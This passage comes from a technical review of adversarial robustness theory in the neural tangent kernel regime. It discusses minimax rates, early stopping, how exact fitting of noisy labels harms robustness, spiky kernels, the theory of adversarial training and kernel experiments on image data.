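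$$R_r(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\bigl(\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

No method can learn every conceivable target, so the theory assumes some smoothness. For a whole number $s$, a function has Sobolev smoothness $s$ if its derivatives up to order $s$ have a finite average square, and the definition extends to fractional $s$. The Sobolev norm measures the total size of these derivatives. The minimax rate is the adversarial risk that the best method can guarantee for the hardest target whose norm stays below a fixed bound. Hou and colleagues prove that, up to constants, it is

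$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The term with $n$ is the error from learning on a finite, noisy sample, and it would be present even without an adversary. As $n$ grows, it falls faster for smoother targets and more slowly in higher dimensions.

The term with $r$ comes from the adversary's perturbation, and more data does not reduce it. Even a perfect model has this error, as in Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic problem, because the target changes by about $r$ times its slope between $X$ and $x'$. For targets too rough to have a slope ($s<1$), the change can be of order $r^s$. A flatter predictor would change less under attack but would be wrong on unperturbed inputs, and the lower bound shows that no trade-off between these two errors improves the rate.

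With $d=10$, $s=5.5$, $r=0.1$ and all constants dropped, the adversary's term is 0.01. The sampling term falls below this at about 6,600 examples, after which more data reduces the smaller term.

### Why early stopping is enough

Hou and colleagues show that for fully connected ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, the NTK's norm is equivalent to the Sobolev norm with smoothness $s=(d+1)/2$, which is 5.5 in ten dimensions. A predictor with a small kernel norm is therefore smooth in the Sobolev sense.

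With the training loss averaged over examples, by time $t$ the network has mostly fitted only the components of the labels whose Gram-matrix eigenvalues exceed $n/t$. Hou and colleagues stop training at

$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)},$$

which is about 100 in the example with 6,600 examples. The proof splits the adversarial risk into two parts:

$$\bigl(\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\bigr)^2\le 2\bigl(\hat f(X)-f^*(X)\bigr)^2+2\bigl(\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)\bigr)^2.$$

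The average of the first part is the ordinary test error, and earlier work showed that early stopping achieves the best rate for it. The other part is how much the predictor varies within the attack radius $r$. Early stopping keeps the predictor's expected Sobolev norm bounded, which limits the mean square of this variation to order $r^2$ in two or more dimensions.

The stopping time does not depend on $r$. A network stopped at the right time for clean accuracy therefore also has the best possible rate against an adversary of any strength, even without training on adversarial examples. In this setting, adversarial training could improve the constant but not the rate.

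Constants still matter in practice, so the best time to stop training can be somewhat earlier when there is an adversary, even if the theoretical rate is the same. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) uses a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. The network's median test error was lowest after 30 epochs without an attack, but after 20 epochs under either of the two attacks.

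The theorem for networks requires the target to have smoothness $s>d/2$, which guarantees that it is bounded, and the network's random initial output to cancel. The network must also be very wide, because the bound on its largest distance from the kernel predictor shrinks only like $m^{-1/12}$ in the width $m$, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about 4,096 times the width.

Setting the stopping time also requires knowing $s$. Hou and colleagues give a version of kernel ridge regression that adapts to an unknown $s$, but its error rate has an extra factor of $\log^5 n$, which is about 50,000 at 6,600 examples, so its value is mainly theoretical. For $s\le d/2$, they reach the minimax rate with a different estimator that removes all frequencies above $1/r$. This estimator requires the adversary's radius, and they prove that no estimator can reach the rate for every radius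 unless it is given the radius.

### Noisy labels within reach

If training continues indefinitely, the kernel predictor converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits every noisy label exactly. An adversary can then move a test input onto a nearby training input with a noisy label, where the predictor's error is as large as the noise in that label.

With many training inputs within reach, the adversary can choose the worst label among them. For Gaussian noise, the largest error among 10 labels is typically about $1.8\sigma$, and among 1,000 labels about $3.4\sigma$. The square of the largest error grows like the logarithm of the number of labels, and the number of training inputs within reach is proportional to $nr^d$. This gives the lower bound that Hou and colleagues prove for the minimum-norm interpolant:

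$$R_r(\hat f_\infty)\ \ge\ D\log(nr^d)\qquad\text{when } nr^d\to\infty,$$

for some positive constant $D$. The risk therefore diverges as the dataset grows, but only slowly. Going from 10 labels within reach to 1,000 raises the typical largest squared error from about $3.3\sigma^2$ to $11.5\sigma^2$.

Their proof uses the values of the predictor only at the training inputs, so nothing in it is specific to the NTK. Peng and Yang work out the cost for interpolation in general. They take the best interpolating method of any kind, for targets in a similar smoothness class, and compute how much it adds to the minimax adversarial risk:

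| Average number of training inputs within reach | Extra adversarial risk from exact fitting |
|---|---|
| Far below one | Proportional to $nr^d$ |
| About one | At least a constant |
| More than a large multiple of $\log n$ | Proportional to $\log(nr^d)$ |

In the top row, $nr^d$ is roughly the probability that the adversary can reach at least one training input. In the bottom row, for a large enough dataset, a predictor that always outputs zero has lower adversarial risk than any interpolant because the target is bounded.

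Peng and Yang also let the predictor miss each label by up to $\delta$. The best rate is achievable again if $\delta$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. They call this mild interpolation, but the largest of $n$ Gaussian noise values is of the same order, so the true target itself is within $\delta$ of every label. If $\delta$ grows only like a smaller power of $\log n$, and $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the adversarial risk cannot fall at any polynomial rate.

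Peng and Yang simulated the effect of adding data in one dimension. They compared ordinary local polynomial regression with a version that interpolates the training data because its weights become infinite at the training inputs. Both have the best possible rate on clean inputs. The inputs were uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, the noise variance was 0.5 and the attack radius was 0.1.

| Method | Adversarial risk, $n=80$ | Adversarial risk, $n=300$ |
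|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local polynomial | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Interpolating version | 1.233 | 2.246 |

On average, 4 training inputs lie within reach in the smaller sample and 15 in the larger one. The largest squared noise value among that many labels is typically about 1.0 for the smaller sample and 2.0 for the larger, so noisy labels within reach can explain most of the interpolating method's risk. Peng and Yang call this growth the curse of sample size.

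The fuel consumption network behaved similarly. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median standard error rose by 14 percent, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under an attack of radius 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. This network was neither very wide nor held in the kernel regime, so the effect is not limited to kernels. The increase was smaller relative to the standard error when the network used all the available features.

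### When the damage begins

Hou and colleagues prove that the logarithmic lower bound already holds at any training time $t>n^{1+6/d}$. The slowest component of the labels shrinks at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, and they show that this eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. Among $n$ random points, that distance is typically of order $n^{-2/d}$. The exponent in the theorem is larger than this suggests because it also has to cover unusually close pairs. (The published proof bounds the distance from the interpolant everywhere and drops a factor of one over the smallest eigenvalue. Following only the errors at the training inputs avoids the problem.)

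They describe this result as a precise account of when the risk diverges, but it only gives an upper bound on that time. An ordinary NTK predictor fails earlier, even without an adversary. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove that for inputs on a sphere, the predictor's expected clean error stays above a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$ once $t$ exceeds the order of $n^{1+1/d}$, however large the dataset. Adversarial risk is never lower than clean error, so it cannot converge to zero either.

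For $n=6{,}600$, $d=10$ and $s=5.5$, with constants dropped, the three results apply at very different times:

| Training time | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | Clean and adversarial error both have the best possible rate |
| From about 16,000 | Clean error no longer converges to zero |
| From about 1.3 million | The logarithmic bound on adversarial risk applies |

None of the three covers the interval between 100 and 16,000. Haas and colleagues have a related result for ReLU NTKs of any fixed depth, with inputs on part of a sphere, that depends on training error instead of time. If the training error falls a fixed fraction below the noise variance, the clean error cannot converge to zero. Fitting part of the noise can therefore keep the clean error above zero long before the predictor interpolates.

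### Spiky kernels

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels exactly while the clean test error still converges to the best possible value. In fixed dimension, Haas and colleagues show that this requires a predictor with very large derivatives. They obtain one by adding a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel $\tilde k$:

$$k(x,x')=\tilde k(x,x')+\rho\,q\Bigl(\frac{x-x'}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

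Here $q$ is a bump of height 1, $\gamma$ is its tiny width and $\rho$ scales its height. Two different training inputs are almost never within $\gamma$ of each other, so the spike adds $\rho$ to the diagonal of the Gram matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. The weights of the interpolant are then approximately

$$\alpha=\bigl(\tilde k(X,X)+\rho I\bigr)^{-1}y,$$

which are the weights of ridge regression, a method that penalizes large norms and does not fit the noise. Away from the training inputs the spikes vanish, and the predictor equals ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At training input $x_i$ the spike adds $\rho\alpha_i$, exactly the amount by which ridge regression misses the label. With suitable $\rho$ and $\gamma$, the interpolant has the best possible clean error rate up to a factor of $\log^2 n$.

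Hou and colleagues attack a kernel of this type that combines the NTK with spikes of width $n^{-3/d}$. With 100 training inputs on the unit interval, each spike is about a millionth wide. Together the spikes cover roughly 0.02 percent of the interval, so a random test input almost never lands on one. But an adversary that can move the test input by up to 0.01 has two training inputs within reach on average, and can move the test input onto the worse one.

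They prove that after training time $n^{1+6/d}$, the spiky predictor's adversarial risk is also at least of order $\log(nr^d)$. This bound is finite for any dataset size, although they call the risk infinite after a finite training time in their introduction. The example separates clean error from adversarial error better than the ordinary NTK does, because the ordinary NTK interpolant already fails on clean inputs.

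Haas and colleagues also produce the spikes in an actual network by adding a small, fast sine wave to the ReLU activation. The wave has an amplitude of only 0.014, but it oscillates so quickly that its slope reaches 1.4, more than the slope of the ReLU. A two-layer network with 20,000 neurons and this activation fitted 15 noisy points on a circle exactly and came close to the best possible test error, while the plain ReLU network did not. They did not test the network under adversarial attack. The lower bound of Peng and Yang holds for every interpolating predictor, so no choice of activation or architecture can remove the adversarial vulnerability when enough noisy labels are within the attack's reach.

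### From ten dimensions to images

In high dimensions, an adversary can rarely reach a training input with a noisy label. A ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions has a volume of about $2.6\times10^{-10}$, so if inputs are uniformly distributed, a training set needs about 4 billion examples for an average of one to fall inside it. A maximum-norm attack of the same size covers more volume, but the training set would still need about 10 million examples. With the 6,600 examples at which the sampling term and the adversary's term were equal, the expected number of training inputs in the Euclidean ball is less than two millionths.

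At that sample size, exact fitting would therefore add almost nothing to the adversarial error of the best possible interpolant. It may add much more to the error of the NTK interpolant, whose predictions start to shift towards a bad label well before the input reaches the mislabelled training point. The lower bounds omit this effect because they include only labels at points the adversary can reach exactly.

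Hou and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. They computed the NTK predictor's adversarial risk over training time for a one-dimensional problem, a five-dimensional problem and a ten-variable medical dataset. In every case the risk fell and then rose, drastically in one dimension but levelling off in the others. With 400 examples and their largest radius of 0.05, an adversary has on average about 40 training inputs within reach in one dimension and fewer than 0.001 in five. Hou and colleagues take the levelling off as confirmation of their lower bound, but the five-dimensional rise probably comes mostly from ordinary overfitting, since the curves without an attack had the same shape.

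The assumptions fit image data even less well. On CIFAR-10, the condition $s>d/2$ would require a target function with more than 1,536 derivatives. Real images also do not fill the cube evenly. If they lie near a set of much lower dimension, more training images may fall within distance $r$ of a given image than the volume calculation suggests, but the theorems assume a density that is positive everywhere in the cube. Peng and Yang conclude that over-parameterized networks are fundamentally incapable of robustness. Their corollary for networks supports this only if the labels are noisy, the sum of squared training errors is at most of order $\sigma^2$, and $nr^d$ is large enough for the extra error to matter.

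### Benign overfitting with more dimensions than examples

When the dimension grows with the dataset, overfitting can be benign without artificial spikes. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that this overfitting still makes the predictor vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though an adversary cannot reach any training input.

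In linear regression with weight vector $\hat\theta$, an adversary with Euclidean budget $r$ can change the output by up to $r\|\hat\theta\|$. The adversarial risk is therefore at least the clean error plus $r^2\|\hat\theta\|^2$, and at most twice that sum. Benign overfitting requires a few input directions that carry most of the signal and a great many low-variance directions, which the predictor uses to store the noise.

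Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise variance 1, and 100,000 low-variance directions, each with variance 0.0001. In those directions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and have a squared length of about 10. Fitting the noise requires a weight vector with a squared length of about $1{,}000/10=100$. On a new input, these weights add a squared error of about $100\times0.0001=0.01$, because the input has almost no component along them. But an adversary with a budget of 0.3, about a tenth of the input's length in these directions, can change the output by 3 by moving the input along the weight vector, which gives a squared error of about 9.

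Hao and Zhang prove that, as $n$ grows, the clean error of the minimum-norm interpolant can go to zero while its adversarial risk goes to infinity, even if the true function is robust. This result requires label noise, because without it the interpolant is a projection of the true weight vector and cannot be longer than that vector. Hou and colleagues cite work by Donhauser and colleagues (2021) in which overfitting harms robustness without noise, but Hao and Zhang describe that effect as mild, comparable to the sensitivity of the true function.

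A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, but Hao and Zhang prove that if the variances and the true weights both decay slowly enough, no penalty keeps the adversarial risk bounded while the clean error falls as fast as it does without a penalty. The clean error may still go to zero, but more slowly. Early stopping of an ordinary NTK in fixed dimension avoids this tradeoff because the interpolant does not have a good clean error rate to begin with.

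The result for the minimum-norm interpolant extends to the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network. This extension requires the input dimension to be much larger than the number of examples, and the width to be much larger than the square of the dimension. In one case, $n$ examples have dimension $n^2$, so 1,000 examples would have a million coordinates each and require far more than $10^{12}$ neurons.

Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model. Hao and Zhang assume that the true function is the network's own linearization around its random starting weights, evaluated at weights within a fixed distance of the start. The target therefore includes the network's random initial output and changes with the random seed. They count any mismatch between this class and the real target as additional label noise. But the mismatch is a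 fixed function of the input, and their theorem requires noise that averages to zero at every input. The high dimension also makes the kernel nearly linear, because the inputs are almost perpendicular, so only its behaviour near an inner product of zero matters.

The mechanism in the linear model does not depend on these assumptions, but it is unclear whether it explains the vulnerability of image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images per input dimension. That is too many for the NTK theorem of Hao and Zhang to apply, and far too few for the divergence result of Hou and colleagues unless the images have a very low effective dimension.

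## Theory of adversarial training in the kernel regime

The kernel formulas so far assume fixed training inputs. Adversarial training changes the inputs at every step, so the closed-form solution no longer applies, even when the kernel stays fixed.

### Training inputs that move

With the squared loss and a budget $r$, the min-max problem of adversarial training becomes

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\bigl(f(x_i+\delta_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

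Let $x_i'(t)$ be the perturbed copy of $x_i$ that the attack finds at time $t$. In the kernel regime, the prediction at any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\Theta\bigl(x,x_i'(t)\bigr)\,\bigl(f(x_i'(t))-y_i\bigr).$$

The kernel values now change as the inputs move, and the inputs move in response to $f$, so the equation is no longer linear.

The trained predictor also contains a kernel function for every perturbed input used in training, rather than the usual $n$. For 1,000 steps on 10,000 images, that is up to 10 million kernel functions. Two kernel functions centred on nearby points, with opposite weights, nearly cancel and leave mainly a slope. The extra terms therefore let training adjust the predictor's slope near an input separately from its value there.

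For a fixed kernel, the outer problem is convex in $f$, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* that the hard part is the inner maximization, which is generally intractable for a nonlinear predictor.

### Convergence of the training loss

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training of a wide network reaches a low training loss without solving the inner problem exactly. Let $L_A(W)$ be the training loss of a network with weights $W$ on the inputs that some attack $A$ produces, and let $L_*(W)$ be the loss on the truly worst inputs within the budget. Their theorem says that at some step $t$ during training,

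$$L_A(W_t)\ \le\ \min_{W\ \text{near}\ W_0}L_*(W)+\kappa,$$

where the minimum covers weights within a small radius of the start, and $\kappa$ is as small as one likes if the network is wide enough.

The proof borrows an argument from online learning, the study of learners that face a new loss at every step. Freeze the perturbed inputs at step $t$. Near initialization the network is almost linear in its weights, so the loss on the frozen inputs is almost convex. Any fixed set of weights $W$ has a loss of at most $L_*(W)$ on these inputs, since they cannot be worse than the worst ones. For an exactly linear model with step size $\alpha$ and gradients of length at most $G$, the usual analysis of gradient descent then gives

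$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_A(W_t)\ \le\ L_*(W)+\frac{\|W-W_0\|^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2}.$$

Small steps and long training make the last two terms negligible. The attack may be arbitrary, even a discontinuous function of the weights.

This guarantee covers only the training inputs and only the attack used in training. If the attack leaves the inputs unchanged, $L_A$ is the ordinary training loss, and the theorem guarantees only that ordinary training converges. A network that PGD cannot fool on its training images might still fail against a better attack, so the theorem does not fully support the abstract's claim that adversarial training finds a robust classifier. The bound also applies to the best step, not necessarily the last.

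For ReLU networks with $H$ trained layers, Gao and colleagues project the weights back towards initialization after each step and require a width of order $R^9H^{16}/\kappa^7$, where $R$ sets the allowed radius. With $H=3$, $R=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the width is about $4\times10^{14}$, ignoring constants. Two-layer networks with a smooth activation need no projection and only a width of order $R^4/\kappa^2$. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) later removed the need for projection in ReLU networks too.

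For the bound to be useful, a robust network must exist near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues assume that the NTK can represent a function that fits the labels at every allowed perturbation of every training input, and show that a wide enough network can then closely approximate it. The required $R$ depends on how close inputs with different labels can get. For example, with the two-layer ReLU kernel, fitting the opposite labels of the two inputs 10 degrees apart takes a kernel norm of 7.6. If an attacker can rotate each input by 3 degrees, the inputs can come within 4 degrees of each other, and the norm must be at least 12.8. Since the required width grows as the fourth power of $R$, it rises at least eightfold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, their bound on $R$ grows exponentially with the input dimension.

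### How much capacity robust fitting needs

Gao and colleagues also argue that robust fitting requires larger models. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A network class with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ can be chosen to fit any labels on $n$ inputs. To fit any labels on any $n$ non-overlapping balls of fixed radius around the inputs, a class needs a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, which also appears in the law of robustness.

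The requirement is this large because the class must handle every labelling of every arrangement of separated inputs. A single dataset can require far fewer parameters. If the two classes lie far apart on either side of a plane, a linear classifier with $d+1$ parameters fits them robustly. *Is robust overfitting inevitable?* also proves that, for a smooth enough target and suitable data, networks with only slightly more parameters than examples can have arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still generalize robustly. The proof shows only that such networks exist, and training might not find them.

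### More random features, higher robust error

A low training loss does not determine the test error. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived the exact test error of an adversarially trained random features model as the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions grow in proportion to one another. The inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is a linear function of the input with a slope of 1, plus noise of variance $\tau^2$. The model has $N$ random features with a shifted ReLU activation, and the training and test attacks both have Euclidean budget $r$.

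Without an attack, the test error shows double descent and is lowest as the number of features $N$ goes to infinity. With an attack, noiseless labels and budgets up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite $N$, somewhat larger than the number of examples, and increases beyond it. For budgets of 1 or more, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, but it stays above $1+\tau^2$, the risk of always predicting zero, at every $N$. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 examples, the results of gradient descent closely matched the formulas.

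A large enough budget makes even the true function worse than the zero predictor, as in Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic problem. This helps explain the comparison with the zero predictor that Hassani and Javanmard call somewhat surprising. At a budget of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the true function has an adversarial risk of 2.63, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor. Shrinking the true function towards zero by the best possible factor lowers its risk only to 1.499. A model with very few features does well here because its output is close to zero.

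The results for weak attacks are more informative. At a budget of 0.1, about 1 percent of an input's length in the simulated dimension, the true function has a risk of 0.62, so learning it is worthwhile. Yet in one plot, with 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the risk increases with the number of features over the whole range. With 1,000 examples per dimension, a model with one feature per 100 examples already has ten features per dimension, which is probably enough to represent a linear target well, so additional features mostly help it fit noise.

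This does not contradict the convergence theorem, because Gao and colleagues bound the loss on training inputs when some robust function fits the labels, while Hassani and Javanmard measure the error on new inputs when the labels contain noise. Extra parameters make it easier to fit noisy labels throughout a ball around each training input, which lowers the training loss but can raise the test error. The law of robustness is also consistent with this result, because it concerns only models that interpolate. As Hassani and Javanmard note, a smaller model that does not fit the noise can be smoother.

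Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, prove that adversarially trained two-layer networks can have near-zero robust training loss and still achieve near-optimal robust test error. The result requires a distributional assumption and a moderate Euclidean perturbation budget.

### Robust overfitting in the NTK limit

Robust test accuracy often rises early in adversarial training and then declines, a pattern researchers call robust overfitting. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, explain the decline by extending the NTK equations to adversarial training.

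To get a solvable equation, they replace the fixed budget with a time limit. The attack on $x_i$ follows the gradient of the loss for a time $S$ at a rate $\eta_i$. They also simplify the attack by using the input gradient of the initial network $f_0$ at the clean input throughout. With one output and the squared loss, the attack then multiplies the error at $x_i$ by

$$w_i=\exp\bigl(\|\nabla f_0(x_i)\|^2\,\eta_i S\bigr).$$

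Their linearized network also evaluates the kernel at the clean inputs instead of the perturbed ones. With a learning rate of 1, the training equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^n\Theta(x,x_i)\,w_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr).$$

This is ordinary kernel training with a weight on each example. An example with $w_i=2$ pulls on the predictor twice as hard for the same error. Fu and Wang give the solution as

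$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\bigr)\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr),$$

where $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each example's weight added up over time. The attack affects the predictor only through $\Xi(t)$. As training continues, the exponential vanishes and the attack's influence vanishes with it. The network ends at the same interpolant as ordinary training, with the same weak points. Fu and Wang call this degeneration, and they argue that early stopping helps because it preserves $\Xi(t)$.

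(The single exponential is exact only if the relative weights of the examples stay constant over time, because matrix exponentials do not combine by adding exponents unless the matrices commute. The conclusion survives. For the vector of errors $e$, the quantity $e^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}e$ falls at the rate $2\sum_i w_ie_i^2$, and every weight is at least 1, so all the errors go to zero. Fu and Wang suggest that strong attacks might prevent degeneration, but by this argument they cannot do so in the linearized model.)

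The simplified attack largely determines this outcome. It exploits the slope of the initial network, which training cannot change, so training can reduce the attacked loss only by fitting the clean labels. Fu and Wang prove that a wide network follows the simplified equations, but they take the input dimension $d$ to infinity along with the width. The inputs then have length of order $\sqrt d$ while the perturbations stay bounded, so moving an input barely changes the kernel. The slope that training adds also shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for a fixed number of examples. Their theory therefore describes attacks on the sensitivity that the network already has at initialization.

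Adversarial training can also do little to help in the kernel regime. At infinite width, $\|\nabla f_0(x_i)\|$ depends only on the length of $x_i$. If all inputs have the same length and the attack uses the same rate on each, every training example has the same weight. Adversarial training then passes through the same predictors as ordinary training, only faster, so stopping ordinary training early would give any robustness that adversarial training has along the way.

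Hou and colleagues contrast this result with the convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues, but the two are compatible because a network can keep reducing its loss on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images declines.

### Flat spots around the training inputs

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, reach a different endpoint because they let the kernel respond to the perturbed inputs. They add a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$ on the kernel norm to the adversarial loss and let the Euclidean budget $r$ and the penalty go to zero together. The result depends on their relative size:

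| Penalty | What the predictor approaches |
|---|---|
| Much smaller than $r^2$ | A function that fits every label and has zero slope at every training input |
| Comparable to $r^2$ | A compromise between the two |
| Much larger than $r^2$, but much smaller than $r$ | The ordinary kernel interpolant |

With almost no penalty, adversarial training can satisfy the constraints imposed by the attack by flattening the predictor around each training input, which makes it change faster between inputs. For two nearby inputs with different labels, the ordinary interpolant is almost a straight line, whereas the function with zero slope at both ends is approximately a cubic whose steepest slope is 1.5 times as large. An attack then changes the prediction very little at the training inputs, but more than before at a test input halfway between them.

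For two nearby inputs and a linear target, Zhang and Li prove that the flattened predictor has a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger test error than the ordinary one. A penalty of order $r^2$ makes both smaller than the ordinary predictor's. For general kernels and many training inputs, they prove only that too small a penalty increases the Lipschitz constant. They assume a smooth kernel, which rules out the two-layer ReLU kernel.

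Fu and Wang's linearized network cannot develop these flat spots because it uses only kernel functions centred on the clean inputs, and once their weights fit the labels, they cannot also adjust the slopes. In this theory, long adversarial training therefore leads back to the ordinary predictor, whereas in Zhang and Li's it leads to a predictor that is worse than the ordinary one away from the training data. Both teams recommend stopping early, which Zhang and Li treat as a substitute for the penalty.

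### Perturbing the kernel's representation

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the intractable inner problem by attacking the kernel's representation of the input. A kernel assigns each input $x$ a vector $\phi(x)$, possibly infinite-dimensional, such that the kernel value of two inputs is the inner product of their vectors. If the attacker can add any vector of length up to $\delta$ to $\phi(x)$, the worst squared error is exactly

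$$\bigl(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\bigr)^2.$$

This is an upper bound on the damage from any change to the input that moves $\phi(x)$ by at most $\delta$. The training problem is convex, and a short sequence of weighted kernel ridge regressions solves it. For clean accuracy, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a $\delta$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Unlike the usual ridge regression penalty, this choice does not require knowing the noise level. However, protection against an attacker with a fixed budget requires a $\delta$ that stays fixed as $n$ grows.

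The upper bound can be too pessimistic. Under the two-layer ReLU kernel, the two inputs 10 degrees apart have representations 0.264 apart. If their labels are opposite, the training problem returns the ordinary interpolant for any $\delta$ below half that distance, 0.132, and the zero function for any $\delta$ above it. Protecting against 3-degree rotations requires $\delta=0.134$, so training returns the zero function. Yet a 3-degree rotation could not have changed the ordinary interpolant's prediction at either input, because its decision boundary is 5 degrees from each. The bound is too pessimistic here because the method also protects against the many perturbed vectors in the representation space that correspond to no input.

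### Tests on image data

Fu and Wang turned their formula into an algorithm, Adv-NTK, which tunes the diagonal of $\Xi$ directly. It builds an infinite-width kernel predictor from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with one adjustable diagonal entry for each image and class, 100,000 in total. It then attacks batches from another 2,000 images with PGD and adjusts the entries to reduce the squared loss on the attacked images. In effect, it learns a separate stopping time for each training example.

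The table gives robust accuracy in percent on the CIFAR-10 test set under ten-step PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The finite networks are 512 neurons or 256 channels wide and were trained adversarially for 20,000 steps on all 12,000 images.

| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | NTK interpolant | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
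| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| 5 convolutional layers | 11.12 | 1.65 | 23.48 |
| 10 convolutional layers | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |

Adv-NTK is far more robust than the NTK interpolant in every row. The comparison with finite networks is less impressive, because where a finite network scored 10.00 percent in every run, it was at chance level and its training had failed. Fu and Wang also report that Adv-NTK beat only the final network from adversarial training, not the best one reached during training. On SVHN with a budget of 4/255, a finite network with three convolutional layers reached 57.07 percent, while Adv-NTK reached 22.83 percent.

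Fu and Wang take the success of Adv-NTK as support for their theory, but their experiment does not compare it with a kernel predictor that has a single stopping time, chosen on the same attacked validation images. This comparison is important because the NTK interpolant corresponds to unlimited training time, and the results of Hou and colleagues suggest that stopping training early would already make it more robust. The comparison would show how much Adv-NTK's 100,000 separate numbers contribute.

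The finite networks test degeneration more directly. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy rose quickly and then declined slowly, as the theory predicts. But the three-layer network still had 26.93 percent robust accuracy at the end, compared with 2.81 percent for the interpolant of its infinite-width counterpart, so it was still far from the ordinary solution. The decline is also consistent with Zhang and Li's account. To distinguish the two accounts, one could measure whether the predictor's slope at training images falls below its slope at test images late in training. Both theories assume a fixed kernel, but in ordinary networks the kernel changes during adversarial training.

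Zhang and Li tested their theory on pairs of MNIST digits, but with random noise instead of an attack. They trained a Gaussian kernel on 100 images, each with 40 noisy copies. For the digits 2 and 7, ordinary kernel regression had a test error of 0.215 and a steepest measured slope of 5.8. Training with noise lowered these to 0.160 and 3.3 at the penalty that gave the lowest test error. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, they were still 0.162 and 3.3, although the theory predicts that too small a penalty makes the predictor worse than the ordinary one. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems. Another possible reason is that 40 random directions cover only a small part of a 784-dimensional space, so the noise cannot flatten the predictor in most directions. Their test with perturbations chosen to maximize the loss used three-dimensional synthetic data, and both test error and slope got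 worse with long training, as predicted.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of kernel methods under attack on real data, covering five image datasets and three tabular ones. Its adversarial training method linearizes the kernel predictor around each training input, which makes the two-class problem convex. The study also measured how far each of 388 FashionMNIST test images had to move before its prediction changed. Kernel logistic regression trained adversarially with a budget of 8/255 was the most robust model by this measure. Even with ordinary training, kernel logistic regression was more robust on the median image than two adversarially trained neural networks.

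These results depend strongly on the kernel and the dataset. Yadav and colleagues used mainly Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, with widths and penalties tuned for clean accuracy. They caution that kernels do not match adversarially trained networks on every dataset. The NTK interpolants in Fu and Wang's experiments were very fragile, as were the support vector machines that Engel and colleagues built from empirical NTKs.

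Yadav and colleagues found that, under ordinary training, robust accuracy mostly increased with the number of random features. Hassani and Javanmard's analysis might suggest the opposite, but it concerns adversarially trained regression with a linear target, and its risk penalizes large outputs even when the predicted class is correct. A direct test would adversarially train random-features models on images and increase the number of features well beyond the number of examples.

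## Measurements on networks that learn features

The kernel results so far rely on an NTK that stays at its initial value. In networks trained for accuracy the kernel changes, but one can recompute it after every epoch. Experimenters have done this to find out how adversarial training changes the kernel, and whether the resulting kernel is what makes a network robust.

### Tracking the kernel

Computing the empirical NTK for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take too long, so experimenters pick a few hundred images and compute their Gram matrix $K_t$ after each epoch $t$. A network with ten outputs has a matrix for every pair of classes, and experimenters usually average the ten matrices that pair a class with itself.

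The distance between the kernels at two times is

$$d(K_s,K_t)=1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_sK_t)}{\|K_s\|\,\|K_t\|},$$

where $\|K\|$ is the Frobenius norm. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and at most 1 because Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues. It ignores scale, so experimenters track the norm $\|K_t\|$ separately. They also track how much of the spectrum lies at the top, as the share of $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ that comes from the largest 10 or 20 eigenvalues.

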